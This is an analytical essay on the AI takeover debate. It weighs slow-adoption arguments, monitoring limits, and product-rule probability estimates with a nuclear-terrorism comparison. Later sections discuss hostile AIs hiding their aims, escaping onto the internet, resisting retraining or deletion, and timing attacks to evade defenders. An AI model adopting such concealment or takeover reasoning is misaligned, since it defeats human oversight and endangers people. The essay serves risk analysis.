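The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 takeover scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive". It cites studies in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this happened without any hospital or law firm formally deciding to adopt AI.

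These figures show how many people use AI, not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for mistakes still writes the prescription, so AI may be doing only a small share of the work. But the surveys also show that institutions have less control over access than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests, and that AI can influence important decisions through a text channel before any committee has considered whether it should.

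The group argues more persuasively that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the few adopters that matter most. AI companies face little regulation and can use their newest models immediately. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their account of slow adoption does not directly cover it. AI Futures Project admits that robots and factories will be harder to change, but it expects advanced AI to help remove those obstacles.

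It also describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Detection and intervention both worked, in the sense that somebody noticed an offensive product and switched it off. If a system had hidden aims, a pause would have to last until people understood the cause, and the company would face the same pressure to restore the service.

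Besides slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They want governments to invest in it through measures such as better computer security and early warning systems. They distinguished the two more clearly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they wrote that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Because biological attacks depend on physical work, defenders could screen orders and track dangerous supplies. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but a hostile AI acting through suppliers would face the same checks.

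They called what governments had done "underwhelming", and had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and transparency. The leading advocates of resilience therefore agree with Sabien about how poorly prepared governments are, but disagree about whether ordinary politics can fix this in time.

AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary precautions would be enough against a far more capable opponent, and compares relying on them to using a secure website to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. But it accepts that monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better.

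### More access, more witnesses

Suppose an AI handles purchasing for a research hospital. It doesn't have to find a supplier, open an account or invent a reason for buying laboratory materials, so it can skip several steps of the emailed-order plan. But it works among pharmacists, accountants and auditors who know what the hospital normally buys. Its access also doesn't automatically combine with that of a copy working for an electricity company. If each has permission to use only its own employer's systems, they have to coordinate, which gives defenders something else to find.

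More witnesses help only if they can tell a harmful act from the ordinary ones around it. Suppose the AI places 10,000 orders a day for many hospitals, and a monitoring program wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Staff then receive about 3,000 false alarms a month. If one order that month is harmful, the program may well flag it, but somebody still has to pick it out from the false alarms. Doctors had a similar difficulty with Epic's sepsis tool, although they were looking for a familiar illness that nobody was trying to hide.

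The people best placed to notice a problem would also suffer if the system stopped. A pharmacist may be the first to question a strange order, but her hospital needs the AI to keep its shelves full. Wide access can therefore make detection more likely but intervention less likely. Defenders probably have the advantage early in adoption, when many people are watching the system and few depend on it. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* argued that three years of work with near-human AI would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. That seems right, because defenders would gain experience during those years but also become more dependent on the AI.

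### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of adoption "a key metric to track". Rising numbers of chatbot users should not change their view much. To change it, they would have to see banks, hospitals or power companies give AI the authority to act in serious matters within a year or two, before it had proved reliable. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes work they co-wrote that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, which would make such premature adoption easier to see. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that persuaded someone to give a small bonus to charity would not refute this prediction, because people often do that anyway.

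The most important evidence for testing the AI Futures Project's view would come from inside AI companies. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint essay by the two camps, the project's members say they expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. If companies automated most of that research and progress did not speed up, they would lose their main reason for expecting AI to overwhelm ordinary controls. Karnofsky's conclusion would weaken if copies of capable systems reliably reported one another's misconduct, even when the copies had a realistic chance of getting away with it.

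Sabien would need to see people switch off something valuable on uncertain evidence, and keep it off while their competitors carried on. An enforceable international agreement would be stronger evidence. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a scenario from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The team presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. If the two governments made such an agreement and kept to it when that required large sacrifices, Sabien's claim that people cannot coordinate in time would be very hard to defend.

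## Can the chances of the steps be multiplied?

A sceptic can estimate the chance that each step of a plan will succeed, then multiply the estimates. Long plans then look almost hopeless, even when each step looks fairly easy. This is the most precise form of the sceptics' argument, but it is easy to get wrong, because the result depends on how the sceptic divides the plan into steps and what they assume about an AI that is already halfway through it.

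### The rule and its assumptions

For a plan with n steps, the chance of an unstopped success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first step works and no defender detects it. Each later p is the chance that its step works undetected, given that all the earlier ones did. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it holds whether or not the steps influence one another. If they are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chances of the others, we can estimate each step separately. Otherwise we have to estimate each step's chance assuming that all the earlier ones worked undetected.

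Suppose each step has a 90 per cent chance of working, whatever happened earlier. A ten-step plan then succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Now suppose defenders also have a 10 per cent chance of detecting each step. The chance that a step works undetected is 81 per cent, and the chance of completing all ten undetected is 12 per cent. With twenty steps, it is 1.5 per cent.

These figures assume that detection always ends the plan and that the AI gets only one try at each step. Both assumptions favour the sceptic. If detection ends the plan only half the time, the ten-step figure rises from 12 to 21 per cent. If the AI can also retry each failed step once, with the same chances of success and detection, the figure rises to 52 per cent.

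### The dispute over nuclear terrorism

Experts on nuclear terrorism had a similar debate in the 2000s. The political scientist John Mueller thought people greatly exaggerated the danger. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), he argued that a terrorist group would have to overcome about 20 obstacles to build and use a bomb. Among other things, it would have to obtain nuclear material through insiders who might betray it, keep a skilled team working in secret for months, and get the weapon to collaborators it could trust.

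Mueller gave the terrorists a 50% chance of overcoming each of the 20 obstacles, which he thought was far too generous. Their chance of overcoming all 20 was still less than one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each obstacle, it was less than one in three billion. His arithmetic is correct, and it is a good answer to the people he was criticising, who argued that no single obstacle was impossible to overcome, because a group might be able to overcome any one of them and still have very little chance of overcoming them all.

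Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, had reached a very different figure, a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. He supposed that two groups were capable of such an attack, and that each had a 30 per cent chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or the material for one. They could attack a site from outside, recruit insiders, buy on the black market or persuade a government to help. He weighted these routes by how often a group would choose them, and estimated that an attempt had a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a weapon or material. He then assumed a 40 per cent chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it.

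Multiplying 20, 40 and 70 per cent gives a 5.6 per cent chance for each attempt. (Bunn's printed calculation has 0.5 instead of the 0.05 in his list of assumptions, but his result is correct for 0.05.) With an average of 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is 3.4 per cent a year, or 29 per cent over a decade. Bunn offered these values as one plausible set and invited readers who disagreed to use their own.

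Bunn counted repeated attempts, while Mueller's figures are for a single attempt, but this difference explains very little of the gap between their estimates. Six attempts in ten years raise Bunn's figure about fivefold, from 5.6 to 29 per cent, and would raise Mueller's one in a million to about six in a million.

Most of the gap comes from multiplying three numbers instead of 20. A 50 per cent chance at each of three stages would give 12.5 per cent, which is more than Bunn's figure for an attempt. To have a 5.6 per cent chance of getting past all 20 obstacles, the terrorists would need about an 87 per cent chance at each. A critic who divides a stage into smaller parts therefore has to give each part a higher chance than the whole stage.

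Which odds are more reasonable depends partly on whether success at one obstacle makes success at the next more likely. A group that has bribed insiders and smuggled material across a border without anyone betraying it probably has good discipline and reliable contacts, which would also help it keep a workshop secret. Several of Mueller's obstacles require those same qualities, so a 50 per cent chance at each is probably too low. But building the bomb requires quite different skills, and Bunn gives all of that work a single 40 per cent chance of success. Mueller quotes two senior Swiss physicists who thought such a group could hardly do it at all.

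Levi (2007) argued in *On Nuclear Terrorism* that a plot that has to get past guards, police, intelligence agencies and border controls may be likely to fail even if each of them is unreliable. He accepted that defences will never be "ironclad" and recommended combining all the available ones. Potter, in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, praised Levi for neither exaggerating the threat nor dismissing it. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Levi complained that people with no realistic idea of how a plot would unfold tend to "demand perfect defenses".

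If a plot must pass five defences that fail independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of stopping it, about 17 per cent of plots will get through. But if all five rely on the same intelligence and either all work or all fail, 70 per cent will. The same problem could arise with AI if a bank, a laboratory supplier and a cloud computing company all used one AI model to screen their customers, because an attacker who could fool the model once could probably get past all three.

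Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that the published estimates differed by up to nine orders of magnitude. (They treat Mueller's one in three billion as an annual risk, although his 2010 article gives it per attempt, but correcting this would reduce the difference only slightly.) They attributed much of the disagreement to event trees, diagrams that divide an attack into a sequence of decisions and outcomes with a probability for each. Engineers use event trees to study nuclear reactors, whose parts have fairly stable failure rates, but terrorists change their plans when they meet an obstacle. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and a similar number of people were killed.

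Some of the numbers also had very little evidence behind them. Bunn gave terrorists a 20 per cent chance of success on the black market, but Downes and Hobbs point out that he based this on only two groups known to have tried it, neither of which succeeded. They conclude that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading, and that models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree.

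Their criticism applies even more strongly to an AI takeover, because there is no record of past attempts and the attacker might be better than any terrorist at getting around obstacles. The product rule can still be useful, but a very small result is weak evidence unless the person who calculated it can defend the individual numbers.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls one misuse of the rule the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who wants an event to look unlikely lists many stages that must all go right, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages at which Trump's campaign could fail and gave him even odds at each.

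Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because an event with a 2 per cent chance will sometimes happen. But even odds made little sense for the later stages. If Trump had already survived the first four stages, Silver would have had good reason to think he had misjudged Trump's appeal, and should have raised his estimates for the last two.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind forecasts that multiply the chances of the steps. One is to estimate each step's chance from the world as it is today, instead of imagining that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Imagining this well is hard, because a run of surprises should change our view of the whole situation. For example, a sceptic estimating the chance that an AI could persuade a stranger to do laboratory work for it has to consider an AI that has already got online, obtained money and produced a workable design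 without anyone stopping it.

Another error is to avoid extreme probabilities. Many people are uncomfortable saying that something is 99 per cent likely, and will say 80 or 90 per cent to be safe. This does little harm to a single estimate, but the error builds up in a long chain. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent cannot give a ten-step plan more than an 11 per cent chance. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and a critic divides it into 24 equally likely conditions. Each condition would need a probability of about 99.6 per cent. If the critic gives each one 95 per cent, which sounds generous, the result is 29 per cent.

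The remaining error is to treat an optional step as a necessary one. In the emailed-order plan, an AI that already handles a hospital's purchasing does not need to find a supplier, and an AI with another way to gain power would not need the biological material. Multiplying the chances of the steps in one route gives only the chance that this route succeeds.

### What the fallacy does not show

The product rule is valid and good forecasters use it routinely, so some people are wrong to cite the fallacy as though it refuted every argument with many stages. Long chains of independent events are unlikely to succeed. Someone who bets on ten football favourites all winning, each with an 80 per cent chance, will lose the combined bet about nine times out of ten. An opponent of the sceptics therefore has to explain which step is optional, or which estimate is too low and why.

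The criticism also applies to some arguments for expecting disaster. One such argument is that developers must solve two dozen separate problems, all at the first attempt, before they can safely build a superintelligence. Even if they had a high chance of solving each problem, they would have a low chance of solving them all. But the problems may not be separate, and a method that solved one might solve many. Someone could have used similar reasoning to predict that computer programs would never make good pictures, because they would have to learn to draw hands and birds and to handle colour and composition, but programs now do all of these well.

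The comparison with pictures is weak in one respect, because developers made many bad pictures before they made good ones. Yudkowsky believes they would not get the same chance with a hostile superintelligence. This difference matters for whether developers can learn from failure, but it does not show that the two dozen problems are independent.

The opposite error is to add the chances of several routes when only one must succeed, which makes an event look too likely. MIRI's remark that a superintelligence can prepare many approaches and needs only one to work could lead readers to make this mistake. Suppose an AI has five routes to power, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. Adding these chances gives 100 per cent, which cannot be right unless the routes exclude one another. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. If they all depend on the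 same ability, so that either all five work or none does, the chance is only 20 per cent.

People who list many routes may also overestimate the chance of each one, just as people who list many steps may underestimate the chance of each step. If the true chance in the example is 2 per cent per route, the figure for independent routes falls from 67 to about 10 per cent. A long list of routes therefore shows very little until someone has examined each route and what the routes have in common.

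### When one cause affects every step

Much of the disagreement about AI is over how capable it will be, a possible common cause that would raise or lower the odds of every step together. An AI far more capable than its opponents will probably do well at most things it tries, while one less capable than people feared may do badly at most of them.

Suppose we think an AI is equally likely to be one with a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at every step or one with a 60 per cent chance. The average is 79.5 per cent. Multiplying that average over ten steps gives a 10 per cent chance of completing them all, but the true chance is 46 per cent. The table shows how the two figures diverge in this example.

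| Number of steps | Average multiplied | True chance of completing them all | Chance of the last step, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 63% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 | 40% | 55% | 92% |
| 6 | 25% | 49% | 96% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 99% |

The last column explains the difference. Each success makes it more likely that we are facing the more able AI, which raises the chance that the next step will succeed. Multiplying the chances in that column for all ten steps, including the ones the table leaves out, gives the correct 46 per cent. The product rule still holds, but it was a mistake to keep using 79.5 per cent after the AI's successes had given us reason to raise it.

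The more able AI completes all ten steps about 90 per cent of the time, and the less able one almost never does. The overall chance is a little under half because we assumed a 50 per cent chance of facing the more able AI. If we had assumed 5 per cent, the overall chance would have been about 5 per cent. A common cause makes the number of steps matter much less than how likely it is that an AI would have such broad and reliable ability, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

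Sceptics can reply that one ability rarely covers every step. An AI may be excellent at writing software but poor at managing laboratory work through other people. The trial with novices pointed to a similar gap between written tests and laboratory work. If five of the ten steps depend on one ability and five on another, unrelated ability, and the odds for each ability are the same as before, the chance of completing all ten is 26 per cent, roughly halfway between the two earlier answers. The more separate abilities a plan requires, the more accurate the sceptics' simple multiplication becomes.

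If defenders also had a separate 10 per cent chance of detecting and stopping the plan at each step, however able the AI was, the 46 per cent would fall to 16 per cent. Random inspections might work like this, but most kinds of detection probably would not, because an AI that is good at carrying out a plan is likely to be good at hiding it.

Earlier successes can also make later steps harder. For instance, each new helper might reveal the plan, and an AI that spends most of its money on equipment has less left for bribes. Multiplying the separate estimates may then give too high a probability, even if each estimate is reasonable. Opponents of the sceptics tend to mention only the dependence that helps the AI, but applying the product rule correctly means counting both kinds.

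When only one success is needed, a common cause has the opposite effect. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in a 2018 NDU Press article that a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear terrorist attack every year would make one almost certain within 50 years. That is correct if the risk is 10 per cent. But suppose the risk is either 10 per cent every year or practically zero every year, and we think the two equally likely. The chance of an attack within 50 years is then about 50 per cent, whereas using the average risk of 5 per cent every year would give 92 per cent. Ignoring a common cause therefore overstates the risk from repeated dangers, although it understates the chance that every step in a long chain succeeds.

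### What the published models multiply

Several researchers have set out the conditions for an AI catastrophe more formally. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident. In their model, six conditions must all hold:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
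2. People build an AI capable of doing so.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum treat each condition as true or false and do not estimate probabilities. Someone who gave each condition even odds and multiplied them would get 1.6 per cent, as Silver did for Trump, with equally weak reasons for the odds. Some conditions also cover much more than others. Almost everything in the dispute over narrow channels, from finding helpers to avoiding detection, falls under one condition, the failure of containment. A critic could divide it into 20 obstacles, as Mueller might have done, or give it a single probability.

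The kind of catastrophe that Barrett and Baum describe requires all six conditions, but some others do not. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI workers could threaten civilisation even if none became superintelligent. Barrett and Baum also assume, for their paper, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If an irreversible loss of control counts as one, the first three conditions are nearly enough, since people would then keep their power only if the AI chose to let them.

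In a 2022 report on the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, Joe Carlsmith put a probability on each of his premises. He gave a 65 per cent chance that it would become possible and affordable to build AI systems able to plan and act with advanced skill, and an 80 per cent chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He gave 40 per cent to the premise that it would be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. He then gave a 65 per cent chance that some systems would seek power in very damaging ways, 40 per cent that this would permanently disempower nearly all humanity, and 95 per cent that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

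Each of these figures assumes that the earlier premises are true, as the product rule requires, and multiplying them gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes to the individual figures are enough to double the original estimate, for example raising the two 65s to 75, the 80 to 92 and the two 40s to 46. Few people could say confidently which set of numbers was better.

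The practical objections to a takeover mostly concern Carlsmith's 40 per cent chance that harmful power-seeking ends in permanent disempowerment. A sceptic who replaced it with 1 per cent would reduce his original total to about 0.1 per cent. But the 40 per cent applies only once AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The sceptic's replacement should be an estimate for that same situation, not the chance that an AI with an internet connection and no helpers could take over the world.

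Not all of Carlsmith's premises are necessary for a catastrophe. Even if safe systems were fairly easy to build, a careless company might still build an unsafe one. His total also leaves out catastrophes after 2070. His figure is therefore too low as an estimate of all AI risk, though it may still be a fair estimate for the route he describes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) rejects a single chain for all cases. It considers AI systems with the wrong goals, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competition that leads to careless deployment. These can lead to disaster by different routes, which the paper says are not "a necessary sequence of stages". Some stages may happen together, and others may not happen at all. The paper opposes multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one formula, because a factor essential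 to one route may hardly matter to another. For example, a person could do great harm with an AI that has very little autonomy.

The chances can be multiplied within one branch of the model. The chance of a permanent disaster that follows a civilisation-scale catastrophe is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that people then fail to avoid a permanent disaster. The other branch covers permanent disasters without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control, and the model adds its probability to that of the first. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and then a 20 per cent chance of leading to a permanent disaster, the first branch contributes 2 per cent. If the second contributes 3 per cent, the total is 5 per cent, and someone who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

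Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates of their own. Their structure avoids treating optional steps as necessary, but it cannot show whether friction makes a catastrophe unlikely. It also covers many routes besides a hostile AI acting through narrow channels, so a sceptic could accept most of them and still think that one would fail.

To use multiplication against every route, a sceptic has to find obstacles that all the routes share. Vermeer's list suggests two: an AI would have to get people to help it and hide its intentions for long enough. If every route requires concealment and an AI has only a 20 per cent chance of managing it, the total chance of success cannot be more than 20 per cent, however many routes there are. This is a better argument than multiplying the chances of the steps in the emailed-order plan, because the AI cannot escape it by choosing another plan. But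 the AI might be able to wait until people trust it more and concealment is easier.

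## Can an AI afford to wait?

An AI that behaved well until it was almost sure of winning would take very few steps that defenders could notice. While it waited, its users would give it more access, as Sabien expects, and people would keep building robots and automated laboratories. Sokolsky's version of the plan is so slow because the AI has to do without them.

### The patient AI

Yudkowsky gave this reply in comments on 18 and 19 September 2021, as part of a published exchange with Bensinger and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety research. Tallinn had suggested that doom might come in "slow motion". He thought that an AI, like the Go program AlphaGo, would try to maximise its probability of winning rather than its speed.

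Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would wait, but he didn't think people would see a slow catastrophe. In his view, the AI would conceal every hostile act while it raised its chance of success from 90 per cent to 99 per cent and then to 99.9999 per cent. It would stop waiting only when any further improvement in that chance was worth less to it than the galaxies it was losing to the expansion of the universe. People might spend a week "already doomed" without knowing it, and then all die within seconds.

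Yudkowsky did expect an earlier period in which the AI would be easier to catch. He thought it more likely than not that an AI would realise it could gain by taking over before it realised it should hide this, and that it would plot openly in between. He feared that its developers would train away the visible plotting and conclude that they had fixed the problem. For that period, he accepted the sceptics' third premise, that defenders can notice something, but rejected the fourth, that they will act on it.

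Whether an AI would wait for its chance of winning to rise from 90 per cent to 99.9999 per cent matters little to the dispute about friction, because an AI with a 90 per cent chance is a disaster either way. Sceptics think an AI acting through narrow channels would start with very poor odds. Anyone who replies that the AI could wait has to explain how its odds would rise from perhaps 5 per cent to 90 per cent without anyone stopping it.

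### What waiting requires of the AI

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists the conditions under which an AI would rationally attempt a takeover. One is an "adequate temporal horizon", meaning the AI cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and then be useful. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. The AI must also behave consistently enough to carry out a plan it chose earlier. People often fail at this, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.

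Both conditions are harder to meet for a plan that takes ten years than for one that takes a week. Carlsmith regards the first as a weak point in the usual arguments for AI risk. Companies want systems that can pursue a goal such as making money over the next year, but those systems won't necessarily care about the distant future. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith writes that many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, although some, such as helping a company grow for five years, are longer. An AI might also acquire long-term concerns by accident. For instance, one trained to avoid causing harm might come to care about harm in the far future.

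Even a patient AI needs a reason to prefer takeover to its best peaceful alternative. In Carlsmith's framework, its preference depends on how much it likes that alternative, how much it would value succeeding, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it would mind failing. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, the peaceful alternative at 40 and a failed attempt at 0. It should attempt takeover if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If it values a failed attempt at −100, because its developers would delete it and undo its work, it needs a chance above 70 per cent.

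Fear of failure therefore makes an AI safer while its odds are poor, but it also means that any attack it does make is more likely to work. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid this calculation by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI has almost no reason to fear failure and can choose a method it doesn't object to, so a slight preference for power is enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is difficult, we need to know much more about what the AI wants and what else it could do.

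### What could go wrong while it waits

Sceptics answer that an AI can't count on people leaving it alone for years. Its developers may discover its goals. They may also replace it with a newer model, or retrain it for an unrelated reason and change its goals without having suspected them. Another AI with different goals may become stronger first.

Yudkowsky conceded some of this in the exchange with Tallinn. An AI might try to escape early if it expected its developers to erase it and install something it couldn't bargain with, and the prospect of a rival superintelligence would make it act sooner. But he thought an AI that had copied itself onto the internet would normally keep hiding there and gathering computing power, unless it was stupid in a very particular way. He also suspected he was biased towards tidy scenarios, and allowed that trouble might start earlier and more chaotically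 than he could foresee.

AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so an AI that waits may be replaced before it acts. Replacement hinders the old model's aim only if the new model has a different one. If the same training methods keep producing the same hostile aim, the old model can wait and leave the takeover to its successors.

Whether an AI can wait may also depend on how firmly it holds its goals, since retraining could change them. *The bullseye framework*, an essay by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, argues that an AI devoted to one fixed goal would treat a rewrite of that goal as a mortal threat and might rebel early to prevent it. An AI whose goals shifted easily during training wouldn't mind the rewrite, but it would be poorly suited to a ten-year plan because it might stop wanting the result.

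The world may also become harder to attack. Carlsmith points out that by the time anyone releases the first superintelligent AI, somewhat weaker AIs will already have worked on computer security and on ways of monitoring their successors, and competing developers' systems will probably be improving too. But he shares Karnofsky's worry that the AIs might join forces, and adds that people would also be in serious trouble if each AI separately stopped taking instructions.

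### The best time to act

How long an AI should wait depends on how fast its chance of success improves and how likely something is to stop it in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 100 per cent after ten years. Suppose also that the AI faces a constant yearly hazard h of being stopped for good. The chance that nothing has stopped it after t years is e<sup>−ht</sup>. A hazard of 0.1 gives it about a 10 per cent chance of being stopped within a year, and a hazard of 0.5 gives it about a 39 per cent chance.

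If the AI plans to act after t years, for any t up to ten, its overall chance of success is

P = (t / 10) × e<sup>−ht</sup>

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the AI's chance of success is growing at a faster percentage rate than the hazard rate, h. The chance is growing at 100 per cent a year after one year, 50 per cent after two years, and 1/t after t years. The AI should therefore act after 1/h years. If 1/h is more than ten, it should act after ten years, because its chance of success stops improving then.

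| Yearly hazard | Best time to act | Chance that nothing stops it first | Chance that the attack works | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 years | 82% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 37% | 50% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 37% | 20% | 7% |
| 1 | 1 year | 37% | 10% | 4% |

With a hazard of 0.1, the AI waits the full ten years and succeeds 37 per cent of the time. With a hazard of 0.5, it acts after two years and succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. It is equally likely to get as far as attacking in both cases, because it waits less when waiting is more dangerous. But every attack works in the first case, so people never see one fail, while four out of five fail in the second. Anything that makes waiting more dangerous for the AI thus makes successful attacks rarer and warning shots more common.

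The example also shows why the two sides can disagree so strongly. If the AI's chances grew by 10 points a week instead of 10 points a year, it would need only ten weeks to be sure of winning. Even with a yearly hazard of 0.5, it would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky imagines something like this, with an AI that waits for a week. Sokolsky expects decades of laboratory work, so he has to imagine an AI that keeps its secret through many changes of model, staff and government.

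Nobody knows how large the hazard is, and it probably wouldn't be constant. An AI might be in most danger early on, before it had learned to hide its aims, and in less danger once its users depended on it. The example also assumes that the AI considers a failed attempt no worse than being stopped while it waits. An AI with a strong aversion to failure wouldn't attack with a 20 per cent chance of success, and might give up on takeover altogether.

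### A thousand AIs and the worst forecaster

The discussion so far has assumed a single AI that knows its chances exactly. If there are many AIs and each has to guess its chances, the first to attack will probably be one that overestimated them. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) names this effect after a player in a well-known online video who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

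The first simulation has 1,000 hostile AIs, each preparing in secret. Each estimates how many years it needs to reach its target, for example an 80 per cent chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is ten years. The estimates average ten, with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between eight and twelve. Most are roughly right, but the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years, and never close to ten.

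With 10 AIs, the most likely time for the first attack moved to about 7.5 years, and the attacker was still hardly ever ready. With three, titotal found a decent chance that the first attack would come on time and about the same chance that it would come four or more years early. We can check these results without a simulation, because the first attack is on time only if every AI guesses ten years or more, and each has an even chance of doing so. That happens one time in eight with three AIs and about one time in a thousand with ten. With three AIs, the chance of an attack at least four years early is about 7 per cent, which is lower than titotal suggests.

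All of those AIs start preparing on the same day. In the second simulation, developers release increasingly capable models over five years. The preparation a model really needs falls from ten years for the earliest to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. The later models are therefore more dangerous and better at judging when they are ready. But a model released at the end of the five years can't be ready before year six, and by then a less capable model has usually attacked. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

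The AIs won only when development was much slower. In that scenario, titotal spread the releases over 50 years, with the preparation needed falling from 100 years to one and the standard deviation from ten years to 0.1. The first attack came from a late AI that had judged its chances correctly. An early AI that needed 100 years but guessed 70 was still waiting in year 50, when a far better one arrived that needed only a year. When titotal cut the initial 100 years to 70, a similar mistake again led to a premature first attack, around year 40. In this model, waiting therefore works best for the AIs if takeover is at first so hard that even a very overconfident AI expects to need most of a century.

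These simulations show when the first attack comes, but not whether it succeeds. Suppose that an AI's chance of victory rises evenly to 80 per cent over the ten years. An attack after 3.8 years would then have about a 30 per cent chance of working, and one after 7.5 years a 60 per cent chance, both too high to be reassuring. For a premature attack to serve as a warning shot, the chance of success must stay low until the preparation is nearly complete, as it might if the plan depended on one piece of technology that the AI finished last. titotal also expects an AI that forecasts poorly to be bad at conquest, which is plausible but not part of the model.

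### Copies, caution and sudden jumps

The results depend heavily on the AIs making their mistakes independently. But a thousand copies of one model were trained the same way and may all be wrong in the same way. If they made all the same errors, they would count as a single AI. The first attack would then be as likely to come late as early, and if it came early, all thousand copies would attack together.

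If the AIs share only some of their errors, the results fall in between. If half the variation in the estimates came from errors common to all 1,000 AIs, the first attack would typically come after about five and a half years, and if nine-tenths did, after about eight. Copies work in different places and learn different things, so their estimates would probably vary somewhat. But a world with four or five leading developers, each running millions of copies, may be closer to titotal's version with three AIs than to the one with 1,000. titotal expects more variety than that, especially if we count each version of a model separately.

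The simulations also assume that an AI attacks as soon as it estimates that its chance of winning is high enough. A cautious AI might wait until it seemed 99.999 per cent certain of winning, so that even a large misjudgement would leave it with good odds. titotal accepts that some AIs might do this but sees no reason all of them would. An AI that valued success enormously might even attack with a one in a million chance of winning, if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

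A capable AI might also understand the argument about the worst forecaster and add a few years to its estimate. Experienced bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the object's value. With 1,000 AIs and a standard deviation of two years, each would have to add about six years for the first attack typically not to come too early. At a yearly hazard of 0.1, an AI would have only a 55 per cent chance of getting through those six extra years. It would also need all the other AIs, even those with poor judgement, to be equally careful.

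The sensible AIs might try to restrain the foolish ones. titotal can't rule out such a cartel but thinks defenders might detect it and its members would be tempted to betray it. Developers might do more than a cartel to remove the foolish attackers, because they test their models before release and tests are most likely to catch clumsy attempts. The first attack to reach the outside world would then come from an AI good enough to pass the tests, and would be more dangerous than the average attempt in the simulation.

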